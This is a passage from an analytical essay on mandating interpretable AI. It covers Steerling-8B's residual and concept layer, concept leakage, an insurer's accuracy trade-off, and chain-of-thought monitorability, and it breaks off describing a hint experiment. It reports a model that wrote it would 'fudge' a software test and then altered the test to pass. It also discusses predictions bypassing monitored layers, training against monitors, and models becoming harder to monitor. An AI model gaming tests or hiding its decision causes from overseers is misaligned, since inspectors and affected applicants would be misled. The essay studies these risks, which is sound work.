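Guide Labs groups the first three as causal faithfulness and the last two as semantic faithfulness. It notes that an additive layer like Steerling's satisfies nativeness and gives exact agreement. Both results follow almost automatically from how Guide Labs defines the residual, so they are less of an achievement than they sound.

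### Why the sum is always exact

Putting the definition of *e* into the sum gives

k + u + e = k + u + (h − k − u) = h

This is true for any *k* and *u*. We can illustrate what it means for the lender with an internal state of only two numbers, *h* = (3, 1), and output weights *W* = (0.5, −2.5). The logit is 1.5 − 2.5 = −1.0, the same refusal as in the first section. We leave out the unknown concepts and compare a trained layer with one that fills *k* with random numbers.

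| Layer | k | k·W | e = h − k | e·W | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | (1.8, 0.2) | +0.4 | (1.2, 0.8) | −1.4 | −1.0 |
| Random | (−7, 4) | −13.5 | (10, −3) | +12.5 | −1.0 |

An inspector who adds up the terms will find no error in either layer. The lender could truthfully advertise an exact decomposition of every score, but that would not be evidence that "income" and "debts" had anything to do with the decisions.

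Guide Labs acknowledges this in its report, which uses the term "residual domination" for a model in which the residual does most of the predicting and the decomposition is exact but "practically vacuous". This can happen because, as long as *e* is present in full, the language-modelling loss is the same for every *k* and *u*, so it does not favour useful concepts.

Residual dropout supplies a reason. When training removes part of *e*, the sum no longer equals *h*, and the predictions get worse unless *k* and *u* already come close to *h* by themselves. In the usual form of dropout, each entry of *e* has a probability *p* of becoming zero, and the surviving entries grow by a factor of 1/(1 − *p*) to compensate. The average squared disturbance to the sum is then

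p/(1 − p) × (e₁² + e₂² + … + e_d²)

The model can reduce this disturbance by making *e* smaller. Guide Labs used *p* = 0.1 in the main training run and later raised it to 0.3, which increased the multiplier from 0.11 to 0.43.

But dropout doesn't favour *k* over *u*. If a pattern such as "lives in a poor postcode" helps prediction, the model can adapt to dropout by moving the pattern from the residual into an unknown concept, where the loan officer would find it just as hard to read.

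### Changing a concept with the residual fixed or recomputed

The same definition makes concept-editing experiments easy to misread. Suppose a tester raises the lender's income term from 0.3 to 1.2. If the tester holds *e* at its old value, the logit rises by 0.9, from −1.0 to −0.1. If the software recomputes *e* from its definition, the residual's term falls from −1.4 to −2.3 and the logit stays at −1.0.

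Neither result shows whether the network relies on income. Adding 0.9 to one term of a sum always raises the total by 0.9, so exact agreement is easy to get, and the first experiment would succeed with the random layer too. The second would show no effect even with an excellent concept layer, because the recomputed residual cancels every edit.

The applicant wants to know what the score would have been with a higher salary. To find out, the tester has to change the salary on the application and run the whole network again, so that *h*, *k* and *e* can all change. The income term might rise by 0.9 while the residual falls by 0.8, so the score would rise by only 0.1.

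*Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) covers an intermediate case. Income and postcode tend to go together, so if someone corrects a wrong income figure in the layer, the estimate of what the residual holds should change too. Existing methods don't make that update. The paper proposes a model that learns how concepts and residual vary together and adjusts one when someone corrects the other. If a statute required only a test of whether "changing a concept changes the output", the developer could choose which of these experiments to run.

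### How much the concepts contribute

Since exactness proves so little, most of the weight falls on coverage and interpretation. Guide Labs measures coverage with a score called concept contribution:

concept contribution = (|k·W_y| + |u·W_y|) ÷ (|k·W_y| + |u·W_y| + |e·W_y|)

The vertical bars mean that minus signs are ignored. The published figure is an average over many predictions on text kept out of training. In an invented prediction where the known concepts contribute 1.0, the unknown concepts 3.4 and the residual 0.6, the score is 4.4 ÷ 5.0 = 0.88, but the known concepts contribute only 1.0 ÷ 5.0 = 0.20 of the total. A regulator who read "88% of the prediction flows through concepts" would probably assume that 88% flows through known concepts such as income.

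Steerling-8B's actual score is 0.876. The release announcement, Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), similarly reported that over 84% of the contribution came from the concept module, but its chart's caption doesn't separate named from unnamed concepts. *Can You See What's Inside?* (Morishige, 2026), an outside engineer's account of running the released model, gives a rough breakdown for one sentence, "Python is a popular programming language". Known concepts accounted for 7–18% at each word-piece, and unknown concepts for most of the rest. One sentence may be unrepresentative, but the result suggests that the invented example is plausible.

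Unknown concepts may still be readable. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* explains that researchers can work out what one represents by checking which words its embedding makes more likely, and presents a sample of 50. This is more direct than a probe on an ordinary network, because the model uses those embeddings to produce its output. But someone has to interpret about 100,000 unknown concepts after training, and Guide Labs' main argument for building concepts in was that interpreting a model after training is unreliable.

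The formula also counts contributions that cancel each other out. In the two-number example, the trained layer scores 0.4 ÷ 1.8 = 0.22, while the random one scores 13.5 ÷ 26 = 0.52. A model would score 0.99 if its known concepts contributed +50, its unknown concepts −50 and its residual −1.0, even though the residual alone would determine the result. Steerling's training works against such cases, since dropout keeps the residual small and the independence loss discourages *k* and *u* from mirroring each other. A law that set a minimum score without requiring those safeguards would give developers less reason to use them.

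### Why Guide Labs kept the residual

A developer can guarantee a perfect score by leaving the residual out, as Guide Labs did in its earlier design. The output step in that design received only *k* + *u*, which *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) describes as cutting the direct path from the internal state to the output.

By June 2026 Guide Labs had compared designs with and without the residual on a model with about 1.5 billion weights. Without the residual, concept contribution was 1.0 "by construction", but the model was much worse at predicting text and never caught up. Its score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation from four options, levelled off at around 31%, against 36% with the residual. Guessing would get 25%, so removing the residual cut the model's margin over guessing by nearly half. Guide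 Labs kept the residual, partly because it didn't know how the drop in performance would grow in a larger model.

This is hard to reconcile with the earlier post, in which Ismail and colleagues reported only a small, constant penalty for the stricter design. A later change to save memory may explain some of the difference. Guide Labs compressed the unknown concepts' embeddings, so *u* can vary in only 256 independent directions while *h* has 4,096. The compression made that part of the model about 15 times smaller, but in a trial it also cut concept contribution from about 0.90 to 0.80, because the model relied more on the residual. Guide Labs judged the memory saving well worth the reduction, and for a company trying to build a competitive model it may have been. Under a mandate, a lender's engineers would face many similar, defensible choices, and each could make predictions depend a little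 less on the concept layer.

Debot and Marra point out a more basic reason for a bypass. Even if the concepts contain all the information a task needs, a layer that only adds them up may be unable to use it. Suppose the lender should approve self-employed applicants who submit business accounts and employees who don't, and refuse the other two combinations. Let *s*(1, 0) be the score for someone self-employed with no accounts, and so on. For any weighted sum of the two facts,

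s(0, 0) + s(1, 1) = s(1, 0) + s(0, 1)

Both scores on the left must be positive, since those applicants should get the loan, and both on the right must be negative, so no choice of weights works. The network has to work out the combination earlier and pass the answer through some other variable. Steerling's output step is also a sum, so it has the same problem with combinations of its concepts. Steerling could encode the answer in the residual, in an unknown concept, or as extra information inside a known concept, which is called leakage.

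Removing the residual from a finished model is a different experiment from training without it. In the February announcement, Guide Labs reported that removing it had only a small effect on several benchmarks. That is much better evidence than an exact sum, because the result could have been different. But benchmark averages can hide changes in individual answers. A model could answer 70 of 100 questions correctly both with and without the residual, but get a different set of 70 right each time.

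Debot and Marra's sidechannel independence score compares individual predictions instead. It is the share of inputs for which the prediction stays the same when the side channel gets a value that doesn't depend on the input. They found that leading models trained only for accuracy depended heavily on their side channels, and that penalizing this dependence during training helped substantially. If the lender's vendor had reported this score, the refused applicant in the first section would have lowered it, because the prediction flips when the residual is left out.

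### A model that looked healthy and steered poorly

If a concept helps produce the output, it should be possible to use that concept to control the output. Guide Labs tests this by adding the concept's embedding to the model's internal states at several layers before the concept module, a method called steering. The module should then detect the concept, and the text should become more related to it.

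Guide Labs tried this on a copy of the model saved near the end of the main training run. It picked 72 concepts at random and had the model continue a fixed prompt for each one. Another language model gave each continuation two scores from 0 to 2, one for how strongly it expressed the concept and one for writing quality. The combined score in the table is the harmonic mean of the two average scores, which is low if either average is low.

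| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Describing the concept in the prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Steering, before repair | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Steering, after repair | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Steering put more of the concept into the text than a prompt did, but it made the writing much worse. It was also unreliable for less frequent concepts. The activations of roughly a third of these stayed near zero at every steering strength, even while the software was adding the concepts' own embeddings to the model's internal states.

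Most of the numbers Guide Labs tracked looked fine. Concept contribution had risen from 0.62 to 0.85 over the run, and three of the four interpretability measures had drifted only modestly. But the measure of overlap between known and unknown concepts jumped in the final third of training, and scores on two tests of knowledge and reasoning had been falling since about the midpoint. Guide Labs expected some of these problems to go away and let the run finish. A regulator who received only the concept contribution figures would have thought the layer was steadily improving.

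Guide Labs attributes the steering failure to a violation of the validity condition, saying that the model had no way to respond to injected concepts because its training included none. One part of the module detects a concept in *h* and another part, the embedding, adds the concept to the output, but none of the four losses directly required the detector to recognize the embedding. Editing the concept layer while holding the residual fixed would still have changed the logits by exactly the predicted amount for every unresponsive concept.

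### The repair

Guide Labs then trained the model on another 150 billion word-pieces in a stage called mid-training. It raised residual dropout to 0.3 and stopped substituting correct labels for the model's own guesses. It also added a penalty for overlap between the known concepts and the residual, and limited each prediction to 32 known and 128 unknown concepts so that a person would have at most 160 to look at.

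Four short phases of this training taught the model to respond to steering. Software injected a concept at words that expressed it, and two new losses trained the model to activate that concept and favour words associated with it. The combined steering score rose from 1.020 to 1.148, close to the 1.156 that prompting had achieved on the earlier checkpoint. Concept contribution rose from 0.851 to 0.876, and the overlap measure fell by 19%. The model also improved on every capability test Guide Labs reported, largely because of better training data and a return to hiding fewer words at a time.

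The steering practice accounted for only part of the improvement in steering. In a shorter trial, Guide Labs ran the same extra training with and without it. The concept score rose from 1.072 to 1.208 without the practice and to 1.244 with it. The quality score was 0.989 without the practice and 1.139 with it. Practice seems mainly to have helped the model write fluently while being steered. These scores are averages, so some individual concepts may still not respond to steering.

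This repair makes steering a weaker test of the explanations. Guide Labs trained the model to react when software injects "Risk and Danger". That makes the concept a better control, but it doesn't show that the concept produced an ordinary sentence about investing when nobody injected anything. The lender could similarly train its network to respond whenever a tester moves the income bar, and still decide real applications mostly by postcode.

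### What the developers claim

Guide Labs' strongest evidence bears on the common assumption that an interpretable model must be a worse one, and that the gap will widen as models grow. Guide Labs trained two types of language model, each with and without the concept module, across a wide range of sizes and amounts of computation. The module made prediction slightly worse, but the models with it improved with extra computation about as fast as those without. Guide Labs describes the difference as a small, fixed offset. The module accounts for about 89% of the weights in a model with a 10-million-weight core but only 4% in Steerling-8B, and with the same list of concepts it would be under 1% at the largest scales.

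The fits to smaller models also forecast Steerling-8B's prediction error fairly well, giving 2.61 when the actual figure was 2.72. The finished model averaged 51.6% on seven standard tests. Six open models of similar size, each trained with roughly 2 to 16 times as much computation, ranged from 48.2% to 67.3%. All six are old by late-2026 standards, but they are reasonable comparisons for a small company's first large model.

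Guide Labs also claims that, by several measures, its model becomes easier to understand as it grows. Ismail and colleagues had worried that larger networks would instead have more capacity "to route around bottlenecks". In the 2026 experiments, larger training runs brought better detection of concepts, less overlap between known and unknown concepts, a larger concept contribution, and a closer match between concept names and the words those concepts make more likely.

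The trends are real but noisy. The fitted curves explain between half and three-quarters of the variation between models, and Steerling-8B's concept contribution was below the forecast of 0.919. Concept contribution can also rise because unknown concepts take over from the residual, which would help a loan officer very little. Guide Labs measured the small performance offset with the residual in place, so it reflects a concept layer that predictions can bypass. The trial without the residual suggests that closing the bypass would reduce performance much more, at least in a small model with compressed embeddings.

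Guide Labs disclaims total transparency. It also says that matching an output to similar training documents doesn't show that those documents caused it, and that its study of concept names doesn't confirm that each individual name is accurate. It requires developers to report the residual openly. It describes the concepts as mostly topics found in passages of training text, which is a significant limit for anyone who wants reasons. A list of topics can show that a refusal letter is about debt, but not why the applicant's debts were too high. The 32 layers before the module turn the input into amounts of each concept, and they remain as opaque as the layers of any other language model.

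### Whether training toward labels only makes a model look interpretable

Soon after the release, simulus argued in a post headed *Steerling-8B*, in *simulus shortform* on the forum LessWrong, that Guide Labs was using "The Most Forbidden Technique". In AI safety, this means training a model on the readings of the tool that people use to inspect it. The model may learn to produce good readings without changing the internal processes the tool is meant to measure. simulus suggested that a network rewarded for matching concept labels could look interpretable even though the concepts had no causal effect on its decisions. The post was a quick reaction to the announcement and invited corrections from people who know the field better.

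The algebra shows that predictions can go around the concept layer. The concept loss trains the module to detect that a passage is about renting a flat, but a network could learn to do this perfectly while the residual cancelled whatever "renting" added to the output. The trial in which concept names lost their meaning with no drop in accuracy also shows that good predictions don't require meaningful concepts.

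But the comparison with the forbidden technique is only partly right. The usual worry is that a model will learn to hide bad intentions if a developer penalizes it whenever a monitor detects them. Steerling's labels describe the text, and the concept loss doesn't reward the model for concealing a topic. Guide Labs also used dropout and the reconstruction loss to discourage the bypass, which a developer interested only in appearances could have skipped.

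The named concepts also seem to have some effect. The words they favoured already matched their names fairly well, scoring 3.73 out of 5, before Guide Labs trained the model to express injected concepts. Morishige strengthened a concept for legal relations between tenants and landlords while the model was completing a sentence about renting an apartment. The text moved from location and amenities to unpaid rent and eviction, and returned to property types and location when Morishige weakened the concept. The strong form of the objection, that the concepts do nothing at all, is therefore wrong about Steerling-8B.

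Predictions may still go around the named concepts. Turning a concept up shows that it can influence the text, but not how much it does so in normal use. The small effect of removing the residual is evidence about known and unknown concepts together. If Morishige's 7–18% is at all typical, most of what the model computes goes through concepts that nobody named in advance. Guide Labs could measure this by switching off both *u* and *e* and reporting how many predictions stay the same with only the named concepts left.

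## How named concepts come to carry other information

Removing the residual and the unknown concepts would force every prediction through named concepts, but those concepts could still carry information that their names don't describe, a problem called leakage. Researchers have studied leakage mostly in concept bottleneck models, which are fairly small networks that predict only from concept scores, as the cat classifier in the previous section does.

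### A score that gives away the answer

Suppose the lender refuses anyone who has a low income (c1) or heavy debts (c2). The network gives each concept a score between 0 and 1, and the screen shows any score below 0.5 as "absent". These are its scores for low income:

| Applicant | Low-income score | Screen | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither problem | 0.30 | Absent | Approve |
| Heavy debts only | 0.45 | Absent | Refuse |
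| Low income only | 0.90 | Present | Refuse |
| Both | 0.90 | Present | Refuse |

The screen is right about income every time. But the network could make all four decisions correctly by refusing everyone whose low-income score is above 0.4, without using the debts score. Suppose a loan officer confirms that the second applicant's income is fine and sets the low-income score to 0. The network then wrongly approves a loan it had correctly refused, even though what the officer entered was true.

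The numbers above are invented, but Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, found the same pattern when they trained networks on the same "c1 or c2" task. When training put little weight on getting the concepts right, the scores for c1 followed the answer more closely than they followed c1 itself.

Mutual information gives a way to say how much has leaked. I(A; B) is the amount by which learning A reduces uncertainty about B, in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. A concept has task leakage if

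I(score; Y) > I(concept; Y)

where Y is the answer the network has to predict. If the four kinds of applicant are equally common, the uncertainty about the decision is 0.81 bits. Learning whether an applicant's income is really low removes 0.31 of them. Learning the score removes all 0.81, so 0.50 bits have leaked. The score also reveals which applicants without a low income have heavy debts, which is called interconcept leakage.

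Training lets concept scores carry other information because it usually minimizes a sum, λ × concept loss + task loss, where λ sets the weight on the concept loss. A standard concept loss for an absent concept is −ln(1 − score), so moving the score from 0.30 to 0.45 adds 0.24. At λ = 0.01, the lowest setting in the "c1 or c2" experiment, this raises the total by only 0.0024. Almost any improvement in the decisions lowers the task loss by more than that, and the concept's accuracy after rounding doesn't change because both scores round to 0.

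### Measuring leakage

Parisini and colleagues turned the definition into a score for each concept:

concept-task leakage = [I(score; Y) − I(concept; Y)] ÷ H(Y)

H(Y) is the total uncertainty about the answer, and any negative result counts as zero. For the low-income score above, the result would be 0.50 ÷ 0.81 = 0.62. A similar formula measures interconcept leakage.

The researchers tested both measures on three artificial datasets and two real ones, which contained 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species and 6,498 images of skin lesions. In one case, the leakage measures distinguished two models that ordinary accuracy figures could not. Both models identified every concept and every answer correctly. When the researchers replaced the models' concept scores with the true values, one model stayed at 100% accuracy, while the other fell to about 33% because its final step had been relying on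 something in the scores besides the concepts.

Across eight versions of the datasets, concept-task leakage had correlations of 0.49 to 0.84 with this kind of loss, compared with −0.06 to 0.82 for an older measure. Concept-task leakage is good enough to compare designs, but a regulator couldn't use one score to predict how a particular model would behave.

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, propose a different quantity:

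I(Y; scores | true concepts)

This measures how much someone who already knows all the true concepts could still learn about the answer from the scores. For the four applicants above, the amount is zero, because true income and true debts together determine the decision. If "low income" were the only concept on the list, it would be 0.50 bits. So this measure detects information that the whole list lacks, but it can miss a score that no longer matches its name. An auditor who relied on it alone would pass the low-income score in the table.

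To estimate leakage, Makonnen and colleagues train one classifier to predict the answer from the true concepts and another to predict it from the true concepts plus the scores, then compare their errors. They tried this on artificial data in which they controlled the leakage. The estimates mostly rose and fell as they should, but they depended heavily on the choice of classifier. XGBoost was the most reliable, while random forests often gave negative estimates, which are impossible for leakage. They have not yet tested the measure on real data.

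A model can also get a very low leakage score by not using its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) applied the two scores from Parisini and colleagues to four kinds of model. An ordinary concept bottleneck model scored 0.0523 for concept-task leakage. An energy-based model scored 0.0017 because it predicted the label from the image rather than from its concepts. The test used only one training run per model, but this explanation doesn't depend on the exact numbers. A law that only capped leakage would reward the lender for making decisions that don't use the bars.

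### Whether there was ever a bottleneck

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) argues that training these models doesn't impose a bottleneck that lets only the named concepts through. Training requires the part of the network assigned to "income" to contain enough information to predict income, but doesn't prevent it from containing other information. In principle, that part could encode the whole application and still meet the requirement.

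To measure how much extra information gets through, they left some attributes off the concept list and tried to recover them from the network's internal numbers, counting only what the true concepts couldn't already reveal. They also built a stricter model that penalizes anything in a concept's part of the network that the concept's true value doesn't predict. The table shows the share of uncertainty about the unlisted attributes that each model's internal numbers removed, and each model's accuracy on the main task. The strict model's figures are for the heaviest penalty.

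| Dataset | Unlisted information, ordinary | Unlisted information, strict | Task accuracy, ordinary | Task accuracy, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (objects) | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D (coloured scenes) | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB (birds) | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 (animals) | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

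The most striking result is on MPI3D, where the task was to name an object's shape. The listed concepts are poor clues to shape, since a model confined to them gets about 25%. The ordinary concept bottleneck model got 99.9%, so nearly all its information about shape must have come through the "concepts" as something other than what they were named for. The researchers chose a weak concept list on purpose, and a lender's list would probably be better. Still, no one could have told from the ordinary model's accuracy that its named concepts had so little to do with the answer.

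Almudévar and colleagues don't regard the strict model's lower accuracy as a defect, because the lost accuracy never came from the concepts themselves. This is convincing for the two artificial datasets. On CIFAR-10, though, the strict model lost more than three points of accuracy and still kept nearly all the unlisted information. The researchers acknowledge that removing all of it is hard when the data vary a lot.

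### Other remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to pass only a yes or no for each concept to the final step, which removes the difference between 0.30 and 0.45, and to train that step separately on the true concepts. Parisini and colleagues found leakage close to zero in such models, although Makonnen and colleagues cite earlier evidence that rounded concepts can still leak a little.

How much accuracy a model loses by using only named concepts depends on how complete the concept list is. With the full list, a final step given the true concepts was almost perfect on both real datasets. When Parisini and colleagues cut the bird attributes from 112 to 22 and the skin-lesion attributes from 18 to 10, its accuracy could reach only about 84% on each. More training cannot raise that limit if the model may use only the concepts.

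Raising λ is a gentler way to reduce leakage, but it works only down to a floor that differs between types of model, and raising it further can stop the model from learning its task. On one artificial dataset, only three of five training runs passed 90% accuracy once λ reached 10. A high λ also doesn't make up for missing concepts. Models with shortened concept lists leaked more in 14 of 15 comparisons. A final step too simple for the task increased leakage in 7 of 9 comparisons, which fits Debot and Marra's argument that if a layer only adds up concepts, combinations of those concepts will be represented elsewhere.

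Concept embedding models, a popular design, represent each concept with a list of numbers instead of a single score, which makes them more accurate but leaves much more room for leakage. In earlier work that Parisini and colleagues cite, removing up to 90% of the bird attributes left such a model's accuracy essentially unchanged. These models can still respond well when someone corrects a concept, because their training includes such corrections. They can learn to store extra clues to the answer in whichever list the correction selects. In an ordinary concept bottleneck model, a bad response to corrections is a sure sign of leakage, but a good response doesn't rule it out.

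### The case for allowing leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake. Real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, because labels are expensive and nobody can foresee every concept a task will need. A model that must recognize reptiles but has no concept for "scales" can either get the information some other way or do badly. People who choose models care a lot about accuracy, so on this view a ban on leakage would mostly produce interpretable models that nobody uses.

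The alternative is what Espinosa Zarlenga calls benign leakage, which has to meet two conditions. Sufficiency means that the rest of the representation, R, keeps everything the input X reveals about the answer beyond the concepts C:

I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

Localization means keeping everything a concept contributes to the answer in the part that changes when someone corrects that concept. A correction then has the effect the user expects and preserves the extra information. To encourage both, developers can penalize wrong predictions when the model receives the true value of every concept.

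The main experiment used the bird photographs with only 22 of the 112 attributes. One model used only those concepts, while a second, leaky model added 500 unlabelled numbers and was trained with the extra penalty. The leaky model identified 73.31% of the birds, and the other identified 47.61%. Their concept scores were about equally good, and the leaky model responded better to corrections. It also seemed to use the concepts in much the same way as the non-leaky model. On average, 4.31 of the five concepts with the largest weights for each species were the same in both models, compared with 4.45 for two non-leaky models that differed only in their random starting points. When the leaky model was trained without the penalty, the overlap was 2.01.

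Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that critics who say leakage makes models less interpretable must define "interpretable" for their claim to be falsifiable. By the field's usual measures, the leaky model looks better.

This is a strong argument against treating all leakage as a fault, and the demand for a definition is fair. But the 26-point gap probably overstates the cost of avoiding leakage. Parisini and colleagues' final step reached about 84% with the true values of 22 bird attributes, so much of the non-leaky model's trouble must come from mistakes in predicting the concepts. Its final step had trained only on true values and had no practice with mistakes. (Their final step was also more flexible, which accounts for some of the difference.)

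Similar weights also don't show that the named concepts decide the outcome, because five large weights on concepts can matter less than 500 small ones on everything else. Leakage clearly harms interpretability if interpretability means faithfulness. Espinosa Zarlenga points out that even a non-leaky model can't fully explain its predictions if its list of concepts is incomplete. Such a model can't fully explain the birds, but its final step uses only the concepts, so they completely account for how that step reached its answer, even when the answer is wrong.

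Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), a group that includes Espinosa Zarlenga, have since found a gap in the defence. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* proves that a model can satisfy localization exactly, come arbitrarily close to sufficiency, and still perform much worse when a user corrects a mistaken concept. The final step has learned how to treat a particular mistake in combination with the residual. Correcting the concept leaves the residual unchanged, so the final step may mishandle the new combination.

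Corrections are also usually partial, since nobody will check hundreds of concepts. The penalty in the original defence covers only the case where someone corrects them all. Suppose the lender's network overstates both income and debts, and the two errors cancel out. An officer who corrects only the income makes the score less accurate. Verghese and colleagues add a penalty for each successive correction that makes the prediction worse. Together, the two penalties made harmful corrections substantially rarer and smaller without reducing accuracy.

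### What a ban on leakage would do

If the defence is right about incomplete lists, a law that forbade leakage would leave the lender three honest options: find more concepts, accept worse predictions, or stop using the network. This may be tolerable for loans, since Cynthia Rudin's evidence suggests that simple models do about as well on spreadsheet data. But the law could rule out most useful models for images or text. It would also need a threshold, because estimates of leakage are noisy and some leakage survives most remedies. The law would also give developers a reason to move the information from the concepts into a residual, where a leakage test on the concepts wouldn't find it.

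Permitting only benign leakage wouldn't protect the applicant either. Leakage is "benign" if it harms neither accuracy nor corrections. If postcode helps predict repayment and isn't on the concept list, sufficiency requires the model to keep it. A lender could therefore meet both conditions and still refuse people because of where they live. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that such shortcuts raise legitimate concerns about fairness and privacy, but sets those concerns aside as a problem for neural networks in general. A legislator can't do that, because those concerns are a large part of the reason for requiring explanations.

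A more workable rule might let the model use outside information if the developer reports how much accuracy depends on it and shows that it includes nothing the law prohibits. The second requirement would be hard to meet for 500 unlabelled numbers.

### Why a firm might prefer the less faithful version

In *Regulation of Language Models With Interpretability*, Kenny and Shah (2024) measured what a firm might gain from a poor concept layer. They worked with a global insurance company on a task where the law requires employees to base their decisions on certain concepts. The model reads a description of a car accident and classifies the insured driver as liable, partly liable or not liable. The dataset contained 42,000 descriptions after Kenny and Shah balanced the three outcomes.

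An expert defined eight concepts, such as "the insured vehicle took no defensive action", and two outside firms marked them in another 2,000 descriptions. The model compares each sentence of a new description with the average of the marked examples for each concept, and predicts from the strongest matches. The expert also decided whether each concept should count for or against each outcome, and training could change only how much it counted.

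Kenny and Shah tried one version that processed each sentence separately and others that processed it in the context of the whole description. They measured concept accuracy as the share of marked sentences that matched their own concept more strongly than any other. Guessing would score 12.5%.

| Model | Liability accuracy | Concept accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 68.68% | – |
| Expert concepts, separate sentences | 60.75% | 45.90% |
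| Expert concepts, sentences in context | 66.28% | 19.77% |
| Concepts learned without labels, in context | 69.01% | 12.27% |

The version with the best concepts lost 7.93 points of liability accuracy. The equivalent loss on a public set of beer reviews was 6.75 points, and Kenny and Shah report the average of the two, 7.34 points. A concept accuracy of 45.9% is less poor than it may sound, because the two firms that marked the concepts agreed with each other only 61.2% of the time, even on a generous definition.

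Reading sentences in context recovered most of the lost accuracy but more than halved concept accuracy. Kenny and Shah suggest that reading sentences separately keeps each one's representation from mixing with the rest of the text. If so, some of the in-context version's accuracy probably comes from leakage, but they didn't measure it.

Suppose a regulator checks that the layer exists, and the insurer's managers check liability accuracy. Both versions with expert concepts have the layer, labeled with the same eight names. The version that reads in context gets 553 more of every 10,000 claims right. It is worse only on concept accuracy, which nobody has asked to see. The managers can choose it without deceiving anyone, because it is the better model on everything they were told to care about.

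The size of the incentive needed to change their minds is easy to work out. If the insurer values each point of concept accuracy at *w* points of liability accuracy, it will prefer the version with better concepts only when

60.75 + 45.90*w* > 66.28 + 19.77*w*

which means *w* must be above about 0.21. With no penalty for poor concepts, *w* is zero. The beer reviews show the same trade-off, with 77.41% task accuracy and 44.32% concept accuracy for separate sentences, against 81.40% and 18.81% for the equivalent version in context.

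The people using the model may not notice the difference. In a pilot study, eight of the insurer's claims adjusters took an average of 110 seconds per claim with the model's help and 123 without it. The group was too small to support a firm conclusion, and the adjusters saw the model's prediction together with its explanation, so either could have made them faster. But an insurer could easily cite a result like this as evidence that its explanations work, even though it would not show whether they were true.

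This is an early result from a small model. Kenny and Shah used BERT, a 2018 language model that classifies text but doesn't write it, and they added the concepts after its main training because their attempts to train everything together had failed. Guide Labs later found a small, fixed drop in performance in much larger models, which is good evidence that not every concept layer will lower performance by seven points. But predictions in those models could bypass the named concepts, while the insurance model had to decide from eight expert concepts. A layer that strict could still greatly reduce a large model's performance.

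## Written reasoning as a required layer

The insurer's strict concept layer lowered accuracy by about seven points, and an expert had to define the concepts first. A chain of thought, the text a language model writes before its answer, needs no list of concepts, and leading models already produce one. So it is probably the least burdensome layer a regulator could require. But the text is an output of the model, and ordinary training does not ensure that it includes every cause of the answer.

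### A layer that developers have already built

The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, explains that developers now train the most advanced models to "think out loud" in writing. A law would only have to require developers to keep doing this, store the text and let inspectors read it.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that reading a model's written reasoning can be far more effective at catching misbehaviour than watching only its actions. Delaney and colleagues mention a model that wrote in its reasoning that it would "fudge" a software test, then altered the test so that the existing code would pass.

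Suppose the lender replaces its network with a language model that reads an application, writes a paragraph of reasoning, and then writes "approve" or "refuse". The model writes one word at a time, and for each word it takes in the application as well as everything it has written so far. When it gets to the decision,

decision = f(application, text)

The application contains the postcode, so the postcode can affect the decision without appearing in the written reasoning. The residual in a concept layer allows a similar bypass.

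Reinforcement learning doesn't stop a model from bypassing its written reasoning if the reward depends only on the decision. A paragraph that cites the postcode and one that cites income get the same reward if both lead to the same decision. Training favours text that helps the model decide well, even if it omits some of what the decision depended on.

### Reasoning the model needs and accounts given afterwards

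A chain of thought is most dependable when the model couldn't reach the answer without it. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, performs a fixed number of steps in sequence for each word it writes. If a problem takes more steps than that, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back, as people do in long division. In the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak (2025) calls this a lucky accident for people who want to monitor models. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) cites earlier work that also concluded that written reasoning becomes a necessary part of the computation on hard enough tasks.

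On an easy problem, the model may have determined the answer before it writes any reasoning. In that case, the written reasoning is an after-the-fact account, even though it appears before the answer.

A lender could get both written reasoning that its model relies on and written reasoning that it doesn't. The model probably has to write figures down to find undeclared debts in three years of bank statements, and an inspector can check those figures. But it probably doesn't need to write anything to decide on a six-line application form. The text may therefore be least reliable for short, routine decisions, which are the ones most borrowers will ask about. It is more useful for catching an AI agent that is planning a long and complicated fraud, because the agent probably has to write its plan down.

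Even necessary written reasoning can leave out causes of a decision. The model might have to write down the applicant's total debts, but not that the applicant's postcode led it to search for those debts so thoroughly.

Models also need written reasoning for fewer tasks as they improve. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models can do more without writing any reasoning as the underlying model gets better at predicting text, and that some changes in architecture also increase this ability. OpenAI also found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can make models better at controlling what their reasoning text looks like. It calls its measures of both abilities imperfect but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent. This may already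 be happening. According to Mills's *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026), OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models did, though not by design. The British AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in tests before release, several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

### The hint experiment

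Researchers test whether written reasoning reports the cause of a model's answer by planting a cause themselves. The method goes back to a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues. Chen and colleagues developed a version with six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Young repeated it on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, in *Lie to Me* (2026). The experiment has four steps.

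1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer. Young used 498 questions, many of them graduate-level science.
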